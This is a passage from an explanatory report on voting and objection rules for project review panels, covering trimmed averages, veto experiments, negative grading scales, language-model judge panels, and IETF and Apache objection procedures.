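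Trimming may not make people report honestly. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) show in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that when group members can coordinate, everyone except possibly one person still reports an extreme unless trimming leaves only the median. In one example, five people want outcomes of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a trimmed average that drops one report from each end, the first three people report 0 and the other two report 1. This leaves two zeros and a one, which average 0.33.

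| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | Result if everyone is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed average | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Trimming therefore moves the result towards the median, but the reports are still dishonest. When Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students, most votes were at the ends of the scale under both averages, but not under the median.

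Evidence from real judges is more encouraging. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores from elite freestyle skiing competitions, which switched in the 2018/19 season from a plain average to a trimmed one that drops extreme scores. Before the change, judges scored men from their own country 0.43 points out of 100 higher than the other judges did, and women 0.58 points higher. Afterwards, they scored the men 0.10 points lower and the women 0.21 points higher. Trimming may not explain the whole change, because the sport introduced an automatic alert for outlying scores soon afterwards. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges may want to look unbiased, and the published results show which scores the organisers dropped.

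### Rationing objections

A panel could limit how often reviewers object instead of how much each objection counts. Reviewers would then save their objections for the worst projects, as voters do with the "storable votes" that economists study.

The difficulty is that the standard for objecting changes over time. Suppose a reviewer can object to only one of ten projects, which arrive one by one. Each project's harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an objection always succeeds. To prevent as much harm as possible, the reviewer should object to the first project only if its harm is above 85. The threshold falls to 50 by the ninth project, and a reviewer who still has the objection should use it on the tenth whatever its harm. A project with a harm of 70 would get through if it was one of the first six, but would be stopped if it came later and the reviewer still had the objection.

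Reviewers may also wait for each other to object. Suppose several notice the same danger, and each values keeping an objection at half of what they would lose if the project passed. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same equilibrium strategy, the chance that nobody objects is 25% when two reviewers have noticed the danger and 42% when five have. The panel can solve this by letting reviewers discuss who will object, or by returning the points used for objections that turned out to be unnecessary.

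Quadratic voting gives reviewers finer control because *v* votes use *v*² points, so each additional vote uses more points than the last. If every vote is equally likely to change the result, reviewers do best to cast votes in proportion to the harm they expect. With 100 points to spend on projects B and C, reviewer 5 would cast about ten votes against B and one against C. If every vote used the same number of points, reviewer 5 would do best to spend them all on B.

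However, this measures each harm only against the same reviewer's other concerns. A colleague who has no serious worries all year could use all 100 points against C, casting as many votes against its small drawback as reviewer 5 casts against B. On a small panel, some votes are also more likely than others to change the decision. Reviewers who can guess which decisions will be close will use their points on those, even if other projects are more dangerous.

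Shankar (2020), in *Negative votes to depolarize politics*, proposes a similar budget for elections, in which each voter divides ten points of support or opposition among the candidates. The winner depends on both net support and how divisive each candidate is. Shankar warns that a voter who merely prefers one candidate can gain by pretending to dislike another. As a safeguard, Shankar would limit the weight of negative votes so that, in a two-candidate contest, one voter's opposition can't defeat a candidate who has another voter's full support. That limit may be fair in an election, but it would stop a panel from refusing project B on reviewer 5's objection alone if the project's champion gave it full marks.

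### Written reasons and scored forecasts

Requiring reasons makes an objection take time instead of using up points. Anyone can write −10 in a second, but explaining who would misuse a method and how takes longer. The explanation also lets colleagues revise their own estimates. Requiring reasons helps less against a reviewer with a rival project, who can probably write something plausible.

Requiring only objectors to give written reasons can also discourage honest warnings. Some reasons are too dangerous to circulate, and a reviewer may have a justified suspicion that is hard to put into words. Giving a zero is easier because it doesn't require an explanation. A panel can reduce this bias by asking everyone who scores near either end of the scale to give reasons.

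A more ambitious approach is to compare reviewers' forecasts with what happens. Suppose a reviewer gives a probability *p* that a project will cause a particular harm within five years. The panel later imposes a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who believes the chance is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting 0% and 0.80 for reporting 100%. Whatever reviewers believe, they minimize their expected penalty by reporting it honestly. But the incentive is weak for rare disasters, because a reviewer who believes the chance is 1% lowers the expected penalty by only 0.0001 by reporting 1% instead of zero.

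Refused projects cause a bigger problem, because nobody finds out what they would have done. Suppose the panel refuses any project with a forecast chance of harm above 10% and scores only the forecasts for approved projects. A reviewer who believes the chance is 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for an honest answer, but can avoid it by saying 11%, so the scheme rewards overstating the risk. If the panel instead gives reviewers 1 minus the penalty for each forecast it scores, they can gain by understating the risk. A reviewer who believes the chance is 20% would get nothing for saying so, but an average of 0.83 for saying 9% and letting the project through.

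The panel could solve this mathematically by approving one in a hundred of the projects it would otherwise refuse, chosen by lottery, and multiplying the penalties on the forecasts for those projects by 100. The expected penalty would then be the same whether the panel wanted to approve or refuse, so reviewers could not gain by changing the decision. But the panel would have to publish project B one time in a hundred to check its reviewers.

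Scoring is safer when the questions will have an answer whatever the panel decides. Reviewers could forecast whether an independent team will get the attack to work in a sealed test, or whether a rival group will publish the same method within a year. The second question also helps establish what would happen under the status quo. Neither question measures the eventual harm, but good forecasts would be some reason to trust the same reviewer's judgment of project B.

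### Why reviewers understate harm

Reviewers who worry about their reputation may understate their judgments. Krumer and colleagues think it plausible that judges who often give extreme scores could hurt their careers. The fear of standing out may restrain a biased judge, but it could also keep a reviewer from reporting a real danger that no one else has noticed.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one project in ten is dangerous. Half of all reviewers are experts who read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, and the rest are right only half the time. Nobody knows who the experts are, including the reviewers. A reviewer who reads a project as dangerous should think there is a 21% chance that it is dangerous.

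Suppose the chair eventually learns the truth about every project and assumes that reviewers reported honestly. A correct report raises the chair's estimate that the reviewer is an expert from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. On average, the estimate will be 26% if the reviewer gives an honest warning and 54% if the reviewer calls the project safe instead.

A reviewer who only wants to look like an expert will not warn the panel unless the project is more likely than not to be dangerous. But a panel that considers a wrong approval ten times as bad as a wrong refusal wants to refuse any project with more than a 9% chance of being dangerous. When the chance is between 9% and 50%, a warning would help the panel but hurt the reviewer's reputation.

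Reviewers who fear losing their place on the panel have a similar problem. Suppose the chair replaces any reviewer whose first three warnings are not followed by harm. If each warning has a 21% chance of being right, and the panel approves all three projects anyway, the reviewer has about a 50% chance of being replaced. If the panel heeds the warnings instead, no harm occurs, so the reviewer has no evidence that they were right.

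Asking reviewers for probabilities would help, because a reviewer who forecasts a 21% chance of harm isn't wrong just because no harm occurs. The chair would have to judge reviewers on many forecasts rather than one. Fixed terms would stop the chair from removing reviewers for unpopular warnings. A panel could also hide objectors' names from applicants and colleagues, although this might weaken the restraint that publicity seems to place on biased judges.

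Using the median score doesn't stop reviewers from misreporting. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers people who rate a language model's answers and want to influence a system that adopts the median rating. In equilibrium, they all give the same rating so that each has an equal chance of being the median, and the system's average error never disappears. Reviewers who want their scores to count could likewise converge on a safe middle score.

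Some reviewers on a panel could easily exaggerate while others understate, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Reviewers with a strong personal stake in the result have the most to gain by exaggerating, while those with uncertain evidence of a real danger have the most reason to keep quiet. The average score would reflect reviewers' personal stakes more than the evidence.

### Choosing several projects at once

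A panel that chooses several projects together may want each group of reviewers to have influence in proportion to its size. It then has to decide whether blocking a project uses up some of that influence. Kraiczy and colleagues analyse two answers.

In their symmetric model, keeping out a candidate you oppose is worth as much as electing one you support. A group's claim is its share of the voters multiplied by the total number of candidates that its members all oppose or all support, with supported candidates counted only up to the number of places. In the asymmetric model, a group is entitled to representation whether or not it has blocked any candidates, and its power to block has a separate limit.

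The two models give different results in the earlier election for ten seats, where 60 voters support the seven disputed candidates and 40 oppose them. Each side also has ten undisputed favourites. In the symmetric model, the minority's claim is 0.4 × (7 + 10) = 6.8. Keeping out all seven disputed candidates would alone satisfy that claim, so the minority might get fewer than four of its favourites.

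In the asymmetric model, the minority is entitled to four of its favourites and can also limit how many of the disputed candidates win. Suppose there are *n* voters and *k* seats, and that *s* voters support at least one candidate in a group while *o* voters oppose all of them. Then at most (*s* − *o*)*k*/*n* of the group can win. Here that is (60 − 40) × 10/100 = 2, so the minority can keep out at least five of the seven disputed candidates but can't insist on blocking them all.

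One rule that meets both guarantees gives voters equal budgets and sets the price of a candidate with *s* supporters and *o* opponents at *s*/(*s* − *o*). It excludes any candidate with at least as many opponents as supporters. The disputed candidates cost 3 each and the others cost 1, so the rule elects six of the majority's undisputed candidates and four of the minority's favourites.

If our five reviewers use this rule to choose up to five projects, each has a budget of 1. Reviewer 1 can pay for project A alone. Project B has one supporter and one opponent, so it fails. But if reviewer 2 also supports B, reviewer 5's opposition only raises its price to 2, which the two supporters can pay with their whole budgets.

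Charging reviewers for blocking, as in the symmetric model, creates a different problem by discouraging them from reporting opposition. In another of Kraiczy and colleagues' examples, five voters fill one seat. Three of them support candidate *b* and oppose candidate *a*, and the other two support candidate *c*. The voters receive money at a steady rate and can spend it on electing or blocking. The three spend theirs blocking *a*, whom nobody supports, and the other two elect *c* before the three can save up again. If the three had not opposed *a*, they would have elected *b*. Reviewers under such a rule would learn to stay silent about dangerous projects they expected to fail anyway, so the panel would have no record of the danger if somebody proposed a similar project later.

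Kraiczy and colleagues suggest a version that checks whether a candidate would win without the objections before reducing the influence of anyone who blocked it. They also think the symmetric model suits votes on opinions or legislation, and the asymmetric model suits elections and public budgets. The asymmetric model fits a review panel better, because warning colleagues about one project shouldn't reduce a reviewer's say over the others.

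Either way, the panel must be free to leave places empty. Talmon and Page give an example in which two voters must fill two seats from two candidates. Both voters oppose the second candidate, who wins a seat anyway.

These rules count objectors but not how much harm each expects, so a −1 from reviewer 5 has the same effect as a −10. A panel worried about rare disasters would be safer screening out the most dangerous projects first and then sharing the remaining places in proportion.

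## What laboratory and field experiments show

Under the theory behind the three-option vote, reviewers must work out when their vote would matter and veto only if their evidence is strong enough. To test whether people do this, economists have had students vote on questions with known answers. Other researchers have given French voters ballots that allow negative grades, and since 2025 several groups have studied vetoes and dissent on panels of language models.

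### Unanimity and the three-option vote in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, turned the jury problem into a game with jars and coloured balls. Under a unanimity rule, subjects often voted against their own evidence, as the theory predicts, and this made their groups more accurate than sincere voting would have.

In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton and colleagues used the same kind of game to compare unanimity with the three-option vote. In 2012, 864 students at the University of Bonn played it in groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar and showed each student one ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was. The blue jar stands for a good project and the red jar for a bad one. If anyone vetoed, the group's decision was red, the status quo.

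Everyone in a group earned 100 points if the group decided correctly and 10 if it did not. Each student played 50 rounds under one voting rule, without discussion, and learned after every round which jar was the true one.

In one version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, the share the theory predicted, and the share there would have been if all the students had followed their own ball.

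| Rule | Predicted errors | Errors if everyone follows their ball | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9.9% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Three-option vote | 9.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| Unanimity | 34.0% | 48.0% | 38.3% |

Groups made three times as many mistakes under unanimity as with the three-option vote, and nearly all the extra mistakes were refusals of good projects. Students used the veto too freely when it was their only way to express doubt. Of those who saw a red ball under unanimity, 47% vetoed, twice the 23% that theory predicts. Guarnaschelli and colleagues had also found too many vetoes. In the Bonn experiment, 31% of students vetoed every time they saw a red ball and 41% never did. Perhaps some voted according to the ball they saw and others tried to compensate for them, which they could not do because a single veto blocks a project.

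When students could also cast an ordinary vote for red, 94.5% of those who saw a red ball did so and only 2.3% vetoed. About nine in ten students never vetoed in those rounds. The groups therefore reached the better of the two equilibria described earlier, in which people normally express a doubt by voting "no".

This supports the three-option vote for panels whose members have mild and equally reliable doubts. But the game leaves out discussion, which may matter more than the voting rule. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which letting people talk before voting greatly reduced the rule's effect, even where theory predicted it would not.

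### A warning that few people see

In the other version of the game, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but so were 70% of the balls in the red jar. Most students saw a blue ball whichever jar the computer had chosen, much as most reviewers would miss a hidden flaw in a bad project. Anyone who saw a red ball should have vetoed, because it was strong enough evidence that the computer had chosen the red jar.

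With the three-option vote, 84% of them did. Groups made the wrong decision 13% of the time with the three-option vote, 10% under unanimity and 29% under majority rule. The difference between the three-option vote and unanimity is not significant.

| Rule | Bad project passes | Good project refused |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44% | 15% |
| Three-option vote | 7% | 16% |
| Unanimity | 6% | 12% |

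The calculation treats every student as average. It matches the observed error rate under majority rule and underestimates it by one or two percentage points under the other two rules. The veto's advantage comes almost entirely from stopping bad projects, which is what a panel worried about severe harm would want.

Bad projects were common in this experiment, since half of the jars were red. A student who saw a red ball could be 97% sure that the jar was red, and would still have been 65% sure after learning that the other eight students had all seen blue balls. If only one project in a hundred were bad, those figures would fall to 23% and 2%. A lone veto would then be justified only if a wrong approval were more than about fifty times as bad as a wrong refusal. The students lost the same amount for either mistake, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how experts would handle such odds.

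Under unanimity, about 10% of students who saw a red ball still voted for blue, although a veto would have left them no worse off on average. Bouton and colleagues suggest that such people may dislike casting the deciding vote. A reviewer whose veto would disappoint an applicant and several colleagues has more reason to hesitate than an anonymous student.

Students used the veto more reliably with practice. In the first 25 rounds of the three-option vote, a quarter of those who saw a red ball cast an ordinary red vote instead of a veto, compared with 12% in the last 25. Reviewers seldom get that kind of practice, because they rarely learn whether a project they refused would have done harm.

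### The same options with different labels

The buttons for the three-option vote were "blue", "red" and "veto". Other students had the same three options labelled "blue", "abstain" and "red". For them, a single "red" vote stopped the project, and "abstain" did what "red" did on the first ballot. The table shows how students voted after seeing a red ball in the version with 70% accuracy.

| Labels | Ordinary vote against | Veto | Wrong decisions by the group |
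|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, veto | 94.5% | 2.3% | 12.7% |
| Blue, abstain, red | 62.2% | 27.6% | 36.3% |

The new labels nearly tripled the number of wrong decisions, and the three-option vote no longer outperformed unanimity. Someone who has seen a red ball is drawn to the button marked "red", even when it is a veto. At the students' average voting rates, the chance that at least one person in a group of nine vetoes a good project is about 9% with the first labels and 68% with the second.

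The labels mattered less when a red ball was decisive. In that case, 90% of the students who saw a red ball used the veto when it was labelled "red", and 84% did when it was labelled "veto". The groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

A ballot should therefore use "no" for ordinary opposition and give the veto a separate name. If a form offers "yes", "abstain" and "no", and one "no" stops the project, reviewers with mild doubts are likely to block good projects by accident. With a separately named veto, a few more people who have decisive evidence might fail to use it, so the form should also explain when to veto. The experiment didn't test such an explanation.

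Bouton's *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* recommends "unanimity with constructive abstention" to the European Council and reports strong laboratory support for it. The rule did well in the laboratory, but under the abstention label, which is close to the European Union's term, it did no better than plain unanimity when the evidence was weak. Bouton and colleagues think wording is unlikely to affect experienced voters, such as members of the Council or the UN Security Council. That is plausible, but their subjects were students, and a scientist who joins a review panel once or twice a year may respond to wording more like the students than the diplomats.

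### Negative grades in French elections

Labels can matter on a grading scale too. The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 both have three grades, and adding up the grades produces the same ranking if voters shift every grade by one. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) tested whether voters do this. During the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, 2,340 voters at five polling stations also filled in experimental ballots on the ten candidates. Voters in Saint-Étienne used 0, 1, 2, and those in Louvigny, a small town near Caen, used −1, 0, 1. The researchers weighted the ballots to match the national result.

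Voters graded candidates −1, 0 or 1 in Louvigny and 0, 1 or 2 in Saint-Étienne. When 1 is added to every Louvigny grade to make the scales comparable, the average grade is 0.82 there and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. François Hollande came first on both scales, but Marine Le Pen came fifth on the 0, 1, 2 scale and eighth on the −1, 0, 1 scale, behind three minor candidates. Jacques Cheminade came last on both, but his score was 13% of Hollande's on the 0, 1, 2 scale and 45% on the −1, 0, 1 scale. If candidates had needed an average above the middle grade, as projects might on a review panel, none would have passed on the 0, 1, 2 scale and three would have passed on the −1, 0, 1 scale.

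Changing the value of the top grade can't undo this effect. Le Pen would regain fifth place if the top grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale counted as 7.5 instead of 1, but François Bayrou, who was second on both scales, would then drop to fourth.

Part of the difference came from how the researchers counted blanks. A blank counted as zero, which is the middle grade on the scale with negative grades and the lowest on the other, so little-known candidates automatically gained from the negative scale. The two groups of voters also lived in different towns, and weighting may not have removed every difference between them.

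Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, avoided both problems in the 2017 election. They randomly gave each of 1,016 voters in Strasbourg one of four ballots and counted a blank as the lowest grade on all of them. The table gives some of the average grades on the two three-step ballots, again with 1 added to those on the negative scale.

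| Candidate | Scale 0, 1, 2 | Scale −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheminade (little known) | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Asselineau (little known) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Hamon (widely liked) | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Mélenchon (widely liked) | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Le Pen (polarising) | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The increases for Cheminade, Asselineau and Hamon are statistically significant, but the changes for Mélenchon and Le Pen could easily be due to chance. All six minor candidates gained significantly on the three-step scale, and five of the six gained significantly on a four-step scale.

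The difference came mainly from voters who did not support a candidate. When they knew little about the person, many chose 0 over −1, although they would have given the lowest grade on the scale that started at 0. When they strongly opposed a candidate, as many opposed Le Pen, they gave the lowest grade whether it was 0 or −1. Baujard and colleagues cite a 1991 survey about success in life in which people also avoided negative numbers, perhaps because a negative number suggests failure and a low positive one only a lack of success.

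For a review panel, this mostly supports using negative scores. A −1 is better evidence of real opposition than the bottom grade of a 0, 1, 2 scale. The drawback is that obscure projects rise in the ranking relative to controversial ones. In a grant round that must spend its whole budget, a project that nobody has examined closely could outrank one with both a champion and a critic. A panel that adds negative scores to its form should also reconsider the score it requires for approval, since reviewers may not adjust their other scores to match.

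The French results also help in choosing the scale's length. A scale of −1, 0, 1 offers only one way to express support, and 73% of voters in 2012 gave the top grade to every candidate they approved of. In 2017, the negative grade increased the use of the top grade on the three-step scale, but not consistently on the four-step scale of −1, 0, 1, 2. A form should therefore have at least two positive steps. A much longer scale may add little, since two-thirds of grades on a scale from 0 to 20 were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. About 9% of ballots on that scale contradicted the same voter's approval votes, compared with under 4% on the three-step scales.

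An election has no correct answer, so neither experiment can show which scale leads to better decisions. The voters were also expressing political preferences, while reviewers estimate harm. Reviewers with a strong reason to fear a project might use the bottom of the scale as freely as Le Pen's opponents did, but those who are less certain could see a negative score as an accusation and give a zero instead. The ballots also went no lower than −1, so they provide no evidence of how people would choose between −1 and −10.

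### Panels of language models

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs and compared the verdicts with known answers. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models block an item raised this to 31%, and 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so among 1,000 comments the four-vote veto would catch 23 of the 75 invalid ones instead of 14, but would also block about 42 valid ones. A low threshold for blocking therefore helps a panel that leans towards approval, but it can't catch errors that almost nobody notices. The researchers also needed human-checked answers to find that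 four was the best threshold, and a panel has few such answers for rare disasters.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests a rule closer to an individual veto. Its judges could mark evidence as conflicting instead of committing to an answer, but did so too rarely. In almost half of the cases where a panel of three wrongly committed to an answer, one judge had marked the conflict and the other two had outvoted that judge. Letting a single mark block the decision raised the share of conflicts that the panel caught from 77% to 89%, but reduced accuracy on items with a clear answer from 78% to 67%. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if missing a conflict is much worse than leaving a clear case undecided.

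A majority that outvotes a single judge may be no more accurate than that judge. On one test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member was right more often than the panel.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studies panels of seven models in which an external check replaces one judge's vote. The check raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote is 4–3. When the vote isn't close, the panel can skip the check without changing the result. Checking only close votes is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but a panel that did this would never check a lone warning about a popular project. A panel concerned with rare harms should investigate a serious objection however many reviewers disagree with it.

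How a ballot describes a harm might also affect the vote. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), models that share a resource propose laws and vote on them after seeing a preview of the effects. In one game, they passed 2 of 157 bills to expel members when the preview identified someone who would be expelled, and 3 of 43 when any expulsions would come later. With only five laws passed, the difference could be chance. The effect would be worth testing on human reviewers, because the victims of a dangerous AI project are usually unknown when the panel votes.

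Vetoes can also stop projects that could have been changed to suit everyone. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each represent a group, and one of them chooses a plan for all three to vote on. If the vote fails, each group receives a fallback payment. When copies of GPT-4.1 played games in which the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, each of which left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two plans, and both benefited every group.

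In 60 later games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the group that stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer put such a plan to a vote in 6 games, or in 31 when it could see how many groups each plan would benefit. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups, and the second group requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second group vetoed it. A record of the vote alone would make that group look like the obstacle, although it had requested a plan that was better for everyone than the fallback.

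Ali told each model its exact payoffs and instructed it to maximise them, whereas a safety reviewer has an uncertain estimate of harm to other people, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would use a veto well. It shows why a panel should record what an objector asked for. If reviewer 5 would accept project B without the part that helps attackers, the panel should be able to vote on that version too.

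## Engineering bodies that record objections separately

Some engineering organisations let reviewers object at two strengths. A weaker objection is recorded and the project continues, while a stronger one stops the project or sends it to somebody more senior. The Internet Engineering Steering Group does this for internet standards, the Apache Software Foundation for changes to its software, and NASA for engineers who disagree with a decision about a spacecraft. The Steering Group also asks objectors what would change their minds, and Apache requires technical reasons for blocking a change.

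### The ballot for internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards for the internet in numbered documents called RFCs. Working groups draft them, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) gives the final review. Its members, the Area Directors, each oversee a field such as routing or security. According to *Handling IESG ballot positions* (Kumari, 2021), the IESG reviews 7 to 14 documents every two weeks, totaling about 200 to 400 pages, and a director has usually not seen a given document before.

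The ballot procedures published by the IESG (2025) give directors four main positions.

| Position | What it means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The director has read the document and supports it | Counts towards approval |
| No Objection | The director is content for it to go ahead | Counts towards approval |
| Discuss | The document needs a fix or a conversation first | Blocks approval |
| Abstain | The director cannot support the document | Neither blocks nor counts towards approval |

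A standard needs at least one "Yes", no "Discuss", and a "Yes" or "No Objection" from two-thirds of the directors who have no conflict of interest. Informational and experimental documents need only one "Yes" and no "Discuss", so one champion is enough unless another director vetoes the document. Project A, with one supporter and four indifferent reviewers, would pass under either rule.

"No Objection" is ambiguous in the same way as a blank on a review form. A director may choose it after reading the document and finding nothing wrong, or because they trust their colleagues on a subject outside their own expertise. The second use keeps documents moving through review.

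A vote of Abstain also covers two attitudes. Some directors oppose a document so strongly that they see no point in discussing it, while others oppose it mildly and don't want to stand in the way. Enough abstentions can still block a standard. With 15 directors, as in 2013, a standard needs ten votes of Yes or No Objection, so six abstentions would stop it.

### What counts as a valid Discuss

A director who enters a Discuss must post the reasons at the same time and should email them to the document's authors and other people affected. The IETF's guidance for directors says the reasons must be clear and actionable, and recommends suggesting a fix.

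A director's reasons for blocking a standard must also be of an accepted kind. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the IESG's published list of these reasons, which the IESG adopted in 2014 and still lists as active. A director may block a standard that nobody could implement, that would create serious security holes or that would damage networks if widely used. A director may also block one for procedural faults, such as a lack of agreement across the IETF.

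Directors may not block a document because they prefer another sound approach, dislike its style or can't see why a feature is needed. They may not paste in an outside expert's review that they can't defend. They should not raise new objections to unchanged text they have already reviewed. The list also forbids an "IOU" Discuss, in which a director blocks a document now and promises to explain later.

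The rules treat unfixable faults differently. A director who thinks a document is fundamentally flawed should normally describe the flaws and abstain, which lets the others approve it. Brian Carpenter defends this arrangement in *IESG voting procedures* (2011), a message to the IETF's mailing list. He argues that one or two directors should not be able to block something they dislike unless they can convince the rest that it is harmful.

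So a director can block a document with a repairable fault but not a hopeless one. That is reasonable if the hopeless document is merely useless, since people can ignore a bad standard. It would be a poor rule for project B, whose danger may be inseparable from its purpose. The criteria do make an exception that lets a director enter a Discuss if a document could cause "significant damage to the Internet", even if the working group wants it published. This is meant to be extremely rare. The exception separates judged harm from lack of support, but a harmful document gets the same mark as one with a broken table, and only the written reasons distinguish them.

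### How colleagues can overrule a Discuss

Most Discusses end when the authors revise the document or persuade the director that no change is needed. The director then usually switches to No Objection. Some directors give up and abstain instead, which the IETF's guidance calls "holding one's nose". If a director leaves the IESG, the successor must adopt the objection or withdraw it.

The IESG also has two ways to overrule an objector. If a document returns to a second meeting with only one Discuss and otherwise has enough votes, it passes unless another director has recorded support for that Discuss. If the group is still deadlocked, its chair can make all the directors read the document and vote yes or no. Approval then requires two-thirds of the votes and no more than two noes.

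One objector can delay a document but may not be able to stop it. Two can force a full vote, and three can block the document in that vote.

Requiring a second objector protects good projects from one person's mistake. In the earlier panel of five equally reliable reviewers, any negative estimate triggered a veto. If a veto required two independent negative estimates, the panel would refuse the good project 18% of the time instead of 58%, and pass the bad one 0.3% of the time instead of 0.01%. But the requirement works badly when a flaw is hard to find. In the earlier example of such a flaw, 92% of bad projects would pass instead of 59%.

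Written reasons make up for much of this, because the second director only has to recognise the flaw once somebody has described it. Under these rules, reviewer 5's Discuss would stop project B at the first meeting. If B's champion brought it back, B would pass unless reviewer 5 had convinced at least one of the other three.

The IESG hardly ever overrules anyone. The IETF lists only one document since 2015 that went through either procedure, an RFC revision in November 2017 that had a single Discuss. Perhaps objectors and authors nearly always reach a sensible agreement, but authors may also give in because that is quicker than fighting. *Qualitative Analysis of IETF and IESG trends* (2008), a complaint sent to the mailing list, says that directors who couldn't convince a working group seemed to use the threat of a Discuss to get their way, and that some were practically writing core parts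 of documents.

*Balancing the Process* (2013), a post from inside the IETF's leadership, is more favourable. At least 90% of documents changed during the late stages of review, and the post's author thought the vast majority of those changes were necessary. But the post acknowledges that document authors and directors sometimes settle changes between themselves without telling the working group. Neither source includes a test of whether the changes improved the standards.

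People also have to enforce the criteria. At a meeting in May 2025, one director thought that some of an absent colleague's comments did not reach the level of a Discuss (IESG, 2025). The director promised to take it up with the colleague, and meanwhile the objection stood and the document waited.

### How often directors object, and how long it takes

The best count dates from 2005, when Bill Fenner searched the records for standards and best-practice documents approved over roughly the previous year and found that 149 of 211 (71%) had received at least one Discuss. Carpenter (2015) passed the figures on to the mailing list in *DISCUSS percentage question*. Fenner had not spot-checked the results, and the count leaves out any documents that a Discuss blocked permanently. The IETF's report for its July 2026 meeting charts submissions, approvals and waiting times, but not Discusses.

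Most successful documents receive a blocking vote, called a Discuss, so the vote clearly doesn't mean that a document is dangerous. Kumari writes that most Discusses occur because the director is reading the document for the first time, and that they often lead to a clearer text. Sometimes the director turns out to be wrong. The IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) tells authors that a Discuss is neither the end of their document nor a personal affront. This probably makes directors more willing to object, but it also makes the rare warning of serious damage harder to distinguish from routine objections.

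IETF's *IESG discuss positions* is a live list of objections that directors have not withdrawn. In mid-2026 it showed 20 blocked documents and four working-group charters. Ten of the documents had been waiting more than a month, the longest for 135 days. Only five had a single objector. The list overstates the typical delay because quickly resolved objections drop off it.

Seven of the 20 documents had a newer version than the one a director had objected to, and one had gone through seven revisions in about five weeks, so the authors weren't responsible for all of the waiting. An objector who asks for changes also has to check them, and a panel that copies the IESG should set a deadline for that check.

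Final review takes up a small part of the time needed to publish an RFC. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) examined 20 randomly chosen documents. They took an average of three years and four months from first draft to publication, including three to four months for wider IETF consultation and IESG review combined. The study does not report how much time Discusses added. TLS 1.3, which protects much of the web's traffic, got through the IESG in 19 days. A document advising against two obsolete encryption methods took 280 days, mostly because the IESG had to decide how to classify an older RFC and nobody was keeping the discussion moving.

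### Votes at the Apache Software Foundation

The Apache Software Foundation supports volunteer projects that write free software, including a widely used web server. Its voting guide lets participants mark a proposal +1, 0 or −1. Anyone can express a view, but normally only members of a project's management committee have binding votes.

For a change to the code, a binding −1 is a veto. The rest of the committee can't outvote it, and it stands until the objector withdraws it. To prevent capricious vetoes, the guide requires a technical justification, such as a security hole or a loss of speed, and a −1 without one has no force.

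Someone still has to decide whether the reason for a veto is technical. The bylaws of some Apache projects, including the data-processing system Hadoop, let any other member with a binding vote confirm that a challenged veto is valid, even if that member disagrees with it. This test excludes vetoes based on personal dislike, but a mistaken technical argument can pass. Colleagues then have to persuade the objector or rewrite the change.

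Apache's guide also describes fractional votes for people who don't want to veto. A −0.9 means the voter strongly dislikes the idea but won't stand in the way if everyone else wants it, and a −0.5 means they dislike it but can't give a rational reason. A vote like −0.5 is useful for a review panel because it lets a reviewer record a vague suspicion without inventing a justification or blocking the project.

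Releases, the packages of code that a project publishes, work differently because nobody can veto them. A release needs at least three binding +1 votes and more +1s than −1s. Participants usually cancel the vote if somebody finds a serious problem, but the person managing the release generally makes that decision.

There are practical reasons for the difference. A vetoed release would hold up everybody's work, including security fixes for the version people are already using, whereas a vetoed change affects one piece of work, and its author can try another approach. By the time of a release, members have also had the chance to veto each change in the package.

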